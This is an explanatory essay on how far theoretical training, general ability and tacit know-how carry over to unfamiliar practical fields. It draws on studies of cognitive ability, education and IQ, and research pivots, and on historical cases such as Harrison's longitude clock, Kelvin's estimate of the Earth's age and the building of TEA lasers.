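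This is some of the best evidence that advanced training can change how people reason about other subjects. Each student's second score is compared with their own first score, so selection can't easily explain the result. If clever people had simply chosen psychology, they would have done well both times.

The difference between psychologists and chemists is also evidence against the idea that studying any difficult theory improves reasoning in other domains, since chemistry is no easier than psychology. Lehman and colleagues' explanation was that psychologists and doctors work with evidence that varies from person to person, so they have to learn how chance can mislead them, while chemists can often rely on two samples of the same substance to behave alike. Suppose a ward introduces a new rota after its worst month for waiting times, and the next month is better. A psychologist may suspect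 that the wait would have fallen anyway, since the worst month is usually followed by a less bad one, while a chemist may be more inclined to credit the rota. Physics was not in the study, but much of it resembles chemistry in this respect, so it would be risky to assume that physicists gain what the psychologists gained. The study also measured written answers, and someone who correctly doubts that the rota helped still doesn't know how to shorten the wait.

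### What general ability predicts

If training explains only part of a theorist's success in other domains, general ability is the obvious candidate for the rest. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number series and shape puzzles. The term "general ability" describes this tendency without explaining its cause.

For a long time, psychologists believed that general ability was among the best predictors of performance in almost any job. They relied mainly on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which estimated the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.51. A correlation of 0 would mean that ability doesn't help predict performance, and 1 would mean that it predicts performance perfectly.

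Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that such figures were considerably too high. The error came from a correction that is often reasonable. Suppose a firm hires only applicants with high test scores. Its employees will all have similar scores, so the correlation between score and performance will be weaker among them than among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards.

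But about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had rarely used that test to hire them, so their scores still varied widely and needed little adjustment. Earlier reviewers made the large adjustment anyway. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that without it, the estimate for general ability falls to 0.31. The data behind the old figure were also at least fifty years old. For studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives 0.22, perhaps because more jobs now depend on teamwork.

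Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that ability can account for statistically.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of differences in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% |

Some critics think that the scores of existing employees vary less than Sackett and colleagues assume, which would justify more of the old correction. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for the continued use of ability tests in hiring and admissions. But even the highest estimate leaves about three quarters of the differences in performance unexplained.

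Measures tied to a particular job do better. In the revised figures, the correlation is 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. This puts the physicist at a disadvantage on her first day, because she lacks knowledge of the job.

Her prospects improve if the hospital gives her time to learn. According to Sackett and colleagues, ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people do in education and training, although nobody has yet rechecked the older findings for the same error. If those results hold up, an able theorist should learn a new field faster than most people, whatever theory she studied.

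### Does education raise general ability?

Training and selection would be harder to separate if studying physics had itself made the physicist more able. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets with over 600,000 people, including only studies that accounted in some way for abler people staying in education longer.

Some studies compared people who had scored alike on an earlier test but then spent different lengths of time in education, and found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Others used changes in schooling laws and found about 2.1 points a year. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s at different times in different places, so researchers could compare young men who differed in little except how long the law had kept them in school. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from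 comparing children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school, though nobody has shown that it lasts into adulthood.

The smallest figure is the relevant one for a physicist because it comes from the studies that cover higher education, but it may be too high. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that a childhood test is an imperfect measure of ability at eighteen. If two children have the same score at ten and only one goes to university, that one was probably already more able at eighteen, and the usual method wrongly counts that difference as an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in data from a large British study, the gain fell to 0.4 points a year. This figure is rough because the adult test covered only numeracy.

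A higher test score may not mean greater general ability. Someone who practises arithmetic will do better on the arithmetic part of an intelligence test without getting better at anything else. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at eleven and took ten different tests at seventy. Those with more education did better on particular skills than their early scores predicted, but the improvement did not come from a gain in the general factor. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the matter with their larger collection of studies, because most of the studies used separate tests and did not measure the general factor.

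### How much of the success could selection explain?

These results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a physicist scores 20 points above the average, or 1.33 standard deviations. If the correlation between ability and performance is 0.31, her expected advantage in an unrelated job is

1.33 × 0.31 ≈ 0.41 standard deviations,

which would put her at about the 66th percentile of people doing that job. With the old correlation of 0.51, it would be the 75th percentile, and with 0.22, the 62nd. So ability alone could make theorists noticeably better than average in other fields, even if their theory were useless there. It could not make most of them outstanding.

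Suppose she spent eight years at university. At 0.4 points a year, her education added about 3 of the 20 points, and at 1.2 points a year it added nearly 10. She would have had the remaining 10 to 17 points without it. On these assumptions, selection accounts for between about half and five-sixths of the advantage her ability gives her. The share would be higher if education raises only particular skills.

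This is a share only of the advantage due to general ability, not of her whole success. If waiting times fall because she applied the flow equation, the calculation leaves that out. It also assumes that points gained at university are worth as much at work as points she already had, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say no study has tested. The correlations come from people employed in their own jobs, most of whom had some relevant training or experience, so the correlations may not apply to a newcomer who has neither.

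None of these studies compares a trained theorist with an equally able person without that training in the same unfamiliar job. Lehman and colleagues came closest by following the same students over time, but the students answered questions rather than doing a practical job such as running a ward.

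## Why can a problem be modelled correctly and still not be solved?

Running a ward better takes more than theory. A theorist must decide what the problem is, choose what to leave out, write the model, solve it, put the answer into practice, then check the result and revise. Failure at any of these steps can leave the problem unsolved.

| Step | The physicist in the hospital | Do theorists practise it in training? |
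|---|---|---|
| Decide what the problem is | Is it the average wait, the few people who wait all night, or those who give up and go home? | Rarely in courses, often in research |
| Choose what to leave out | She ignores patients who come back the next day | Rarely in courses, often in research |
| Write the model | Growth of the queue = arrivals − patients treated | Yes |
| Solve it | Ten arrive an hour and staff treat nine, so after eight hours there are eight more people waiting | Yes, constantly |
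| Turn the answer into action | Find another doctor, pay for her, and persuade the consultants to change the rota | Hardly ever |
| Check the result and revise | Time the waits again and find out why they haven't fallen | In research, though usually by checking a prediction |

If the staff treated ten patients an hour, the queue would stop growing, but the eight extra people would still be waiting. The physicist therefore recommends treating eleven an hour, which would clear them in another eight hours. Her answer is correct, but recommending a faster rate does not by itself shorten anyone's wait.

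Courses concentrate on the middle steps of solving a problem. *Making expert processes visible* (Verostek, Griston and colleagues, 2022) points out that many physics exercises state the assumptions, so the student only has to pick the right principles and apply them. For example, a student who is told to "ignore air resistance" doesn't have to judge whether it matters.

The physicist Brian Ridley makes a similar point about the later steps in *Are physicists useful?*. When a company develops a transistor, the basic equations are usually known, but people still have to choose approximations and then make a device that works efficiently at a reasonable cost. Ridley adds that it is useless to invent something that nobody wants or can afford. This is his opinion as a physicist, not the result of a study.

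### When nobody has fixed the question

An ill-structured problem is one whose goal, permitted moves or test of success is not fixed at the start. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon gives the example of an architect designing a house. The client may know his budget and how many bedrooms he wants, but he can't list everything that would make the house a good one. The architect has no list of possible houses to choose from. She settles one part at a time, and each decision raises smaller problems that are easier to define. If she chooses a flat roof, for example, she has to work out how to drain it.

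Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems, and that people spend much of their problem-solving effort structuring the problem. On his account, an architect knows what to consider next because each decision brings relevant facts to mind. A physicist might be just as good at calculating the load on a beam but may not think to ask where the bins will go.

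Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that some planning problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive formulation. Poverty was one of their examples. Someone who thinks people are poor because they lack skills will want to know about schools, while someone who blames a lack of jobs will want to know about the economy. Each needs some idea of the remedy before they can say which facts matter, so a planner can't finish understanding the problem before starting to solve it. Rittel and Webber also thought that planners get only one attempt, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works out and then undo its effects.

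Most changes made to fix a hospital's problems seem reversible. Managers can try a new rota for a month and return to the old one if it fails. But suppose one rota would cut the average wait by twenty minutes, and another would help only the sickest patients. A physicist can estimate the effects of both, but she can't use physics to decide which the hospital ought to prefer.

### Longitude: the right equation and no clock

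Some problems stay unsolved even when everyone agrees on the question. For example, the goal and the test for finding a ship's longitude, its east-west position, were clear in 1714, when the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies.

The theory was easy too. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour. If the Sun is at its highest above a ship when a clock set to London's solar time shows three in the afternoon, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes, so on a six-week voyage the clock may gain or lose at most

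120 seconds ÷ 42 days ≈ 2.9 seconds a day.

A clock that lost a minute a day would be 42 minutes slow by the end of the voyage. That error would cause the navigator to misplace the ship by more than 1,100 kilometres near the equator.

Isaac Newton told a parliamentary committee in 1714 that a clock could in theory be used to find longitude at sea, but that nobody had made one that could cope with a ship's motion and with changes in heat, damp and gravity. He expected the solution to come from astronomy. In the 1720s he told the Admiralty that a watch could help sailors keep track of their longitude for a few days, but could not help them find it again once they had lost it.

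One astronomical method of finding longitude uses the Moon as the hand of a clock, since it moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. At that speed, an error of a sixtieth of a degree in the Moon's predicted position makes the time wrong by about two minutes and the longitude by half a degree. Newton had the right law of gravity, but the Earth and the Sun both pull on the Moon, and nobody could solve the resulting equations exactly. His predictions were wrong by several sixtieths of a degree. Astronomers did not have good enough tables until the 1750s, when Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer, produced them by combining the theory with observations.

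John Harrison, a clockmaker who had trained as a carpenter, tried to build the clock. He couldn't use a pendulum, because a rolling ship disturbs its swing. Heat also weakens a watch's spring, which makes the watch run slow. To cancel this effect, Harrison fastened a strip of brass to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel, so the double strip bent as it warmed and shortened the working part of the spring. He also had to reduce friction, keep the driving force even, and keep the clock going while someone wound it.

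Harrison finished his first sea clock in 1735 and his second about four years later. He realised that the second would keep poor time whenever a ship turned, because turning pushed the weights on its balances outwards. The third took him about nineteen years and still wasn't accurate enough. His fourth, finished in 1759, was a large watch, about 13 centimetres across, with a fast-moving balance that the ship's motion hardly affected. On a voyage to Jamaica that began in 1761, it lost only about five seconds in 81 days, after a correction for its known daily rate. On a second trial, to Barbados in 1764, its error was about 39 seconds, a third of what was permitted. Harrison received his final payment in 1773, when he was eighty.

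John Harrison took nearly thirty years to get from his first designs, around 1730, to a successful watch, and a better equation for longitude would not have shortened the work. Other theory might have, because Christiaan Huygens had published the laws of centrifugal force in 1673, and a physicist could perhaps have warned Harrison about its effect on his second clock.

### Kelvin: the wrong Earth, solved correctly

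Harrison had the right model and spent decades turning it into a working device. A theorist can also solve a model correctly and get the wrong answer because the model leaves out something important. The best-known case is an attempt to work out the age of the Earth. That was not a practical problem, but a theorist could easily make the same mistake in a hospital.

The ground gets hotter with depth. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this fact to estimate how long the Earth had been cooling in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, presented in 1862. He assumed that the planet had begun as hot, solid rock, that its surface had cooled almost at once, and that the interior then lost heat only by conduction through the rock.

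American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. After 5 minutes, the outer centimetre has cooled, and after 20 minutes, the outer two centimetres. As the cool layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply from the surface inwards, so someone who found the turkey could work out how long it had been there. For the Earth, the rise in temperature with depth near the surface, G, is

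G = T / √(πκt), so t = T² / (πκG²).

Here T is how much hotter the rock was at the start than the surface is now, κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, and t is the age. Kelvin took T to be 7,000 °F, his estimate for melting rock. He used a κ of 400 square feet a year, based on measurements of rocks near Edinburgh, and G was roughly 1 °F for every 50 feet.

t = 7,000² ÷ (π × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 97.5 million years

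In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 98 million years. He gave a range of 20 million to 400 million years because he knew his measurements were rough.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 46 times Lord Kelvin's main estimate. According to American Scientist, inaccurate measurements do not explain the error, because the same calculation with modern values still gives less than 100 million years.

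John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake. In 1895 he wrote in the journal *Nature* that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions instead. If only the outer 50 kilometres of the Earth is solid and the material below it churns, convection keeps bringing heat up to the bottom of the solid layer. The cool layer then stops thickening, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer. Perry calculated that the measured rise would fit any age up to two or three billion years.

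Kelvin had reasons to think the Earth's interior was solid. In experiments, melted granite and slate shrank by about 20 per cent as they froze, so he argued that any early crust would have broken up and sunk. His work on the tides also suggested the Earth was stiffer than glass. But the tides pull one way for only a few hours, and rock that stays stiff for that long can still flow over millions of years.

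Kelvin knew that shoemaker's wax behaved like this. He liked to show people a layer of it with bullets on top and corks underneath. The wax seemed solid, but within a year the bullets had sunk through it and the corks had risen. He used the demonstration to illustrate the ether, which physicists then believed carried light. Perry deliberately mentioned the wax when he argued that rock might flow, adding that a thousand million years is "a long time, and the forces are great". A hint was enough for most of the students who had read about the general, but Kelvin missed the connection despite Perry's hint and having done the experiment himself.

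Kelvin answered a different part of the objection. Perry had also suggested that rock might conduct heat better when it is hot, and in another letter, *On the Age of the Earth*, he extended the mathematics to rock whose properties change with temperature. Kelvin's reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, describes measurements of five kinds of rock. Two conducted heat about as well when hot, and three conducted it less well. The argument had moved from whether rock flows to how well it conducts heat, a question both men could treat with equations and laboratory tests.

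By then Kelvin also knew from experiments that a typical basalt was completely liquid at 1,300 °C, far below the 3,871 °C (7,000 °F) he had assumed. Because the age depends on the square of the temperature, this correction alone would have cut his estimate to a little under 10 million years. After he allowed for the effect of pressure on melting and for changes in the rock's heat capacity, his estimate came close to the geologist Clarence King's figure of 24 million years.

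Better mathematics and measurements had therefore taken Kelvin further from the truth. His equation assumed that heat moved through the Earth only by conduction, and solving it, however accurately, could not show that this assumption was wrong. Perry's evidence against it was that passages in mines slowly close up and layers of rock wrinkle.

A second method didn't expose the mistake either. Kelvin had separately estimated that the Sun could have shone for at most 100 million years, and King thought the agreement between the two ages strengthened the case. But the estimate for the Sun was also wrong, for a different reason. Nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

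Kelvin would have got nearly the same answer for the Earth's age if he had included heat from radioactivity in his model, although many people blame his error on not knowing about it. American Scientist explains that this heat arises throughout the mantle, the layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick beneath the crust. In 100 million years, conduction would bring heat to the surface from only about the outer 100 kilometres.

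### Can theorists choose good assumptions in a new field?

Research theorists generally have to choose their own assumptions, as Kelvin did, so they aren't limited to problems that other people have set up for them. Verostek and colleagues interviewed 11 theoretical physicists, each about a project they had recently finished, and counted 128 mentions of assumptions.

Nine of the eleven theorists described starting a project by noticing an assumption they could change. One read a paper about static wormholes and asked whether the opening would be larger or smaller if the wormhole rotated. Six said they went back to their assumptions when something went wrong, such as a prediction that didn't match an experiment. So theorists get practice at framing problems and revising models, even if their textbooks offer little of it.

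The interviews also suggest that much of this skill depends on knowing the field. A physicist whom Verostek and colleagues call Dr Dunn studies the magnetic fields of stars and other large objects. He said he decides which terms to drop from an equation by relying on his experience of solving similar equations and his knowledge of what effect each term has. Some of this knowledge may be tacit. A biophysicist treated a cell as a plain box, which was reasonable because she was studying how structures form inside it. Someone who didn't know what cell walls do couldn't be sure it was safe to ignore them.

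Another physicist, Dr Fisher, made a mistake despite his experience. He tried a standard method on a circuit element that looked almost the same as ones he had studied before, but the small differences made the mathematics unmanageable, and he was stuck for two years. Then he noticed a resemblance to a technique from a quite different area of physics and solved the problem in days. His wide knowledge of theory helped, although both areas were within physics.

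A theorist who changes subject may have to study for a long time before choosing a question. *Making expert cognitive processes visible* (Verostek, Griston and colleagues, 2022) describes a particle physicist who became interested in fluids. He spent over a year reading, giving talks and teaching a course on the subject, and persuaded a mathematician to help him learn it. After that he found a place to start, a property of fluids whose mathematics he understood better than most specialists because of his training.

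These are only eleven people's recollections, and the researchers did not compare these people with anyone else or test them outside physics. Still, it seems likely that the habit of questioning assumptions can carry over to a new field, but that learning which ones to question takes time there. A physicist in a hospital may well ask what her model leaves out, but she may still need a nurse to tell her that patients who are ready to go home are occupying beds because the pharmacy hasn't sent their medicines.

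### What theory is good for

Theory can save people from attempting the impossible. Before Dr Dunn studies a proposed cause of a magnetic field in detail, he checks whether that cause has enough energy. If it doesn't, he drops it.

Kelvin used the same argument against the geologist Charles Lyell, who had suggested that chemical reactions inside the Earth might renew their own heat in an endless cycle. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself and runs for ever. He was right, and he needed very little geology to see it, because the laws of energy are the same in every field. By the end of the century, geologists had accepted that the Earth has a finite age and that they should try to calculate it.

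A newcomer can use this kind of argument on her first day. If the managers plan a larger waiting room, the physicist can tell them before they build it that the extra space will not stop the queue from growing.

Theory also shows people what to measure. Anyone who knew the longitude equation could calculate that a clock needed to keep time to within three seconds a day, and so could reject most clocks without testing them at sea. Kelvin's equation showed that the rise in temperature with depth was worth measuring carefully, and he had urged geologists to survey it.

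Even a model's failures can be informative. Geophysicists now use Kelvin's cooling equation for the ocean floor, which forms at volcanic ridges and cools as it moves away from them. The equation explains the depth of most of the seafloor but fails near the ridges, where water circulates through the rock and carries off heat. They can use the size of the discrepancy to estimate how much water is flowing.

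The physicist can do the same in the hospital, much as scientists did in wartime operational research. If the staff aim to treat eleven patients an hour and ten arrive, the queue should shrink by one an hour. If it stays the same length, either eleven people an hour are arriving or the staff are treating only ten, and she can find out which by counting people at the door.

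## Is practical skill a kind of knowledge that theory cannot supply?

A nurse's feel for running an emergency department is know-how, the ability to do something well, as distinct from knowing facts about it. On a bad night, she may move one patient to a corridor, ring the laboratory about another, and send a tired junior doctor off to eat. If asked how she decides, she could explain some of it, but might then say that you get a feel for it.

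Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is distinct from knowing facts. If know-how consists of facts, it seems the physicist could get it by reading, but otherwise no amount of theory will give it to her.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or see that it fits, or see how to apply it. (Students who had memorised the story about the general failed in much the same ways.)

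Ryle was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule or fact and then carrying it out. His main objection, which he restated in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is that nobody could ever begin. The argument needs four premises:

1. To do something intelligently, a person must use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. That knowledge consists in knowing some proposition, a statement that is either true or false.
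3. To use a proposition, a person must first consider it.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.

Suppose a man sees someone drowning. The first three premises imply that he must consider a suitable proposition before he acts, perhaps that a rope is safer than swimming out. The fourth implies that he could do this stupidly, for example by considering something irrelevant. To pick the right proposition, he must know how to pick. But the second premise implies that this knowledge is also knowledge of a proposition, which he must consider first, and so on without end. Since people do sometimes act intelligently, at least one premise is false. Ryle concluded that we cannot define knowing how in terms of knowing that.

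The third premise is the weakest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without considering any proposition, though she knows that the door opens that way. If people can use facts without considering them, the regress never starts, even if know-how is knowledge of facts.

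Ryle's defenders can replace the third premise with a weaker one, that using a proposition requires knowing how to use it. But braking at a red light may be more like a reflex than a separate action that needs its own know-how. And if using a proposition always required further know-how, using know-how presumably would too, so Ryle's own account would lead to the same regress.

The regress argument refutes the idea that skilled people consult a rule before every move, and some scholars think Ryle meant it to do only that. It doesn't show that know-how differs from knowledge of facts. The weak chess player is better evidence for that difference.

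### Knowing that this is a way to do it

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. One argument for their view comes from grammar. Someone who knows where her piano is knows a true answer to the question "where is it?", and someone who knows what to do in a fire knows a true answer to "what should I do?". In the same way, someone who knows how to make pasta knows a true answer to "how could I make pasta?", and knowing one recipe is enough.

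One objection is that people can know such an answer and still be unable to do the thing. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows this fact but may still be unable to swim.

Stanley and Williamson reply that she does not grasp the fact in the right manner. Their account, with this condition added, is that

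a person knows how to do X if and only if, for some way w of doing X, she knows that w is a way for her to do X, and she grasps this in a practical manner.

Their term for the last part is a "practical mode of presentation". Grasping one fact in two ways is not strange in itself. A man watching a shop's security screen sees a customer whose bag is hanging open. He does nothing until he realises that he is the customer, and then he closes the bag. The fact stays the same, but he can act on it only once he grasps it as a fact about himself.

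### The coach who can no longer dive

A diving coach used to perform a difficult somersault but can no longer do it because she injured her back. She can still explain when to tuck and when to open out. Does she know how to do the somersault?

Ryle treated skill as a disposition that people exercise in what they do, which suggests that a diver whose body can no longer make the movements has lost her skill. Some philosophers on his side would say that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the present means to use it, like a pianist who has lost her arms. That is harder to accept in her case than in the case of a diver who simply has no pool, where it is easy to accept.

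The other account also has trouble with the coach. She still knows that this way of moving is a way to do the dive, and Stanley and Williamson themselves thought that a ski instructor might know how to do a stunt he can't perform. But under their definition she must know a way for *her* to do the dive, and with her injured back this isn't one. If "a way for her" includes what she could do after her back healed, it should also include what the beginner could do after a year of lessons, which would mean that the beginner already knows how to swim.

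So neither account gives a clear verdict, but comparing the injured coach with a second coach, who has never dived but has learned to give exactly the same explanation, makes both accounts clearer. The injured coach seems to know something more. If both were suddenly fit, she would probably manage the dive first. Stanley and Williamson can describe this difference by saying that she alone grasps the facts in a practical manner, and Ryle can describe the same difference by saying that she has kept part of a disposition.

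Both coaches may have a separate skill, coaching. Ryle thought that giving good advice about how to behave requires its own abilities, such as putting things into words and impressing them on other people, and that someone can have these and still behave badly. A club can hire either woman as a coach, but neither can take a diver's place in a competition.

### Does the "practical manner" concede Ryle's point?

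Several critics think that the practical manner is know-how under another name. John Koethe, for example, worried that it presupposes what Stanley and Williamson set out to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that it can't fill the gap between knowing the fact and knowing how. In one of his cases, a skilled swimmer loses her memory of how she swims. She learns from a recording of herself that she can swim that way, with her body just as it is, but she would still drown.

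Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea of grasping a task practically by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. Similarly, a recipe that includes "fold in the egg whites" gives enough instruction only for a cook who can already fold. On this proposal, a person who grasps a task practically can perform each of its parts and put them together, so she must be able to perform the task.

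This makes the practical manner clearer, but accepting it means accepting the part of Ryle's view that matters for transfer. If grasping a fact practically requires being able to act on it, then telling someone the fact isn't enough to give them the skill, as Ryle said of the chess player. Philosophers can still dispute whether know-how is knowledge of a fact.

Evidence from amnesia also leaves the question open. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. The improvement can't have come from remembering new facts about the task. But before each trial, someone had to tell him what the task was, and he could not do it intentionally until then. His skill seems to have required both practice and knowing what the task was.

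### Building a laser from the published description

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know and use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle. According to the *Introduction* (2014) to a book on the subject, he even thought that wholly explicit knowledge was unthinkable.

The sociologist Harry Collins pointed out in *The TEA Set* (1974) that even algebra depends on some tacit knowledge. A pupil has to know that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in ink, and that the *x* in the next exercise may stand for a different number. A teacher can't name the week when a class learned to use symbols, as they could for solving equations.

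To study how such knowledge spreads, Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. Gas lasers can produce more power at higher pressure, but an electric discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem with pulses too short for an arc to form, and announced its design, the TEA laser, in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

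Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of information that he mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period. Every laboratory that passed on the knowledge had built a working laser. He heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

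Many attempts failed even after a visit, and the builders had to go back or telephone again. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why the copy didn't work, and gave up.

Rivalry was one reason the written descriptions fell short. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that physicists put enough in an article to prove that they have built the device, but always too little for a reader to build one. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed.

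The diagram omitted some details that were plain to anyone who had seen a working laser. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that the circuit included a large, heavy capacitor. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

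In other cases, the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. Another found the electrodes impossible to machine. A third British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins thought that sharing this could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

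Collins found laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, so he could easily have missed a physicist who had worked alone from the journals. To check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no such person. He acknowledged, however, that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well, and that someone might still build the laser from published sources.

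These were physicists copying other physicists, and most of them probably knew the theory well enough. As with the longitude clock, knowing the theory was not enough to build a working device. A physicist who moves to a hospital will probably depend even more on the people already there, because she shares less of their background.

### Cannot be written down, or has not been

The missing facts about the laser were not mysterious. "Keep the capacitor close to the electrode" is a short sentence, and so is "banister rail will do". Collins later complained that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is, in a passage that Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds, which a hospital could illustrate like this:

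| Kind | What it is | In the hospital | How the physicist could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Things that people could describe if someone made the effort | Which radiographer to ring for a scan after six | Ask, or watch |
| Somatic | Things our bodies can do but we cannot describe how | Finding a vein by touch | Practise |
| Collective | Knowledge that belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language | How to tell a consultant that he is wrong | Spend time among the staff |

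One skill can involve more than one kind of knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic, or bodily, knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of what drivers expect.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge (2013)* disputes the last kind, collective tacit knowledge. It argues that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, not that any knowledge belongs to the group. The physicist has to spend time with the staff in either case.

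Much relational knowledge can be conveyed just by describing it better. Collins found another example in measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Russian scientists made the measurements about twenty years before others, who had tried for years, managed to repeat them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help other laboratories reproduce such results.

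When people say that a skill can't be written down, they may mean only that nobody has done it yet, or they may mean that a description wouldn't help. A scientist might one day describe every movement of a nurse's fingers as she finds a vein, but a beginner who had read the description would still need to practise. More writing would solve only the first problem, for people and perhaps for AI systems that learn from text.

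It therefore matters less to the physicist than it seemed to whether know-how is knowledge of facts. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the nurse's feel for a bad night is knowledge of facts, but the physicist may still have to work there before she can grasp them in a practical way. She also lacks ordinary facts, such as when the pharmacy closes on Saturdays, which she could easily understand if told but can't derive from the physics of flow.

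If Ryle is right, the physicist isn't shut out either. He counted mathematics and scientific method as know-how too, and thought people acquire know-how through practice, examples and correction. She already has a great deal of it from her own field and can learn more in the hospital the same way. She should ask the nurses what they know, but also work a few night shifts with them, because they may be no better than the laser builders at saying which details matter.

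## How well do specialists do when they take on another field's problems?

Scientists change fields often enough for researchers to measure how well their work does afterwards. The largest study suggests that a physicist who moves into hospital research, for example, should expect her first papers there to do worse than her physics papers. A study of prize contests seems to show the opposite, with outsiders beating specialists at problems in the specialists' own field. Both results can be true, because the contests gave outsiders several advantages that changing fields does not.

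### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They call a change of direction a pivot, and measure its size by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited over the previous three years:

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity treats each list of citations as an arrow, with one dimension for every journal. It is 1 when the lists cite the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common. Suppose the physicist's recent papers cited a physics journal 3 times and an engineering journal 4 times, and her new paper cites the engineering journal 4 times and a medical journal 3 times. Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the products gives 3 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 16. Each arrow has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity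 is 16 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If her new paper had cited only medical journals, the pivot size would be 1.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest.

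This gap could arise if weaker researchers change direction more often. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each researcher's papers with one another, and the gap shrank. Physics World reports that a researcher's low-pivot work was 2.1 per cent more likely to be high-impact and their high-pivot work 1.8 per cent less likely. These figures are probably percentage points, because the method estimates differences in probability. If so, the gap within one researcher's work is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 across all papers, and most of the penalty remains. If they are percentages of a 5 per cent chance, the gap within one researcher's work is only about 0.2 points, and differences between researchers explain nearly all of the 5.2-point gap.

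Even within one career, people choose when to move, and someone may leave a subject because they have run out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers whose reason to move had little to do with their own ability. When a journal retracts a paper, people building on it may have to find something else to work on. The study followed researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers, along with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had relied on the retracted paper moved further from their earlier research and produced high-impact work less often. This is good evidence that moving itself makes high-impact work less likely, although losing a result they needed may have hurt the researchers' work in other ways.

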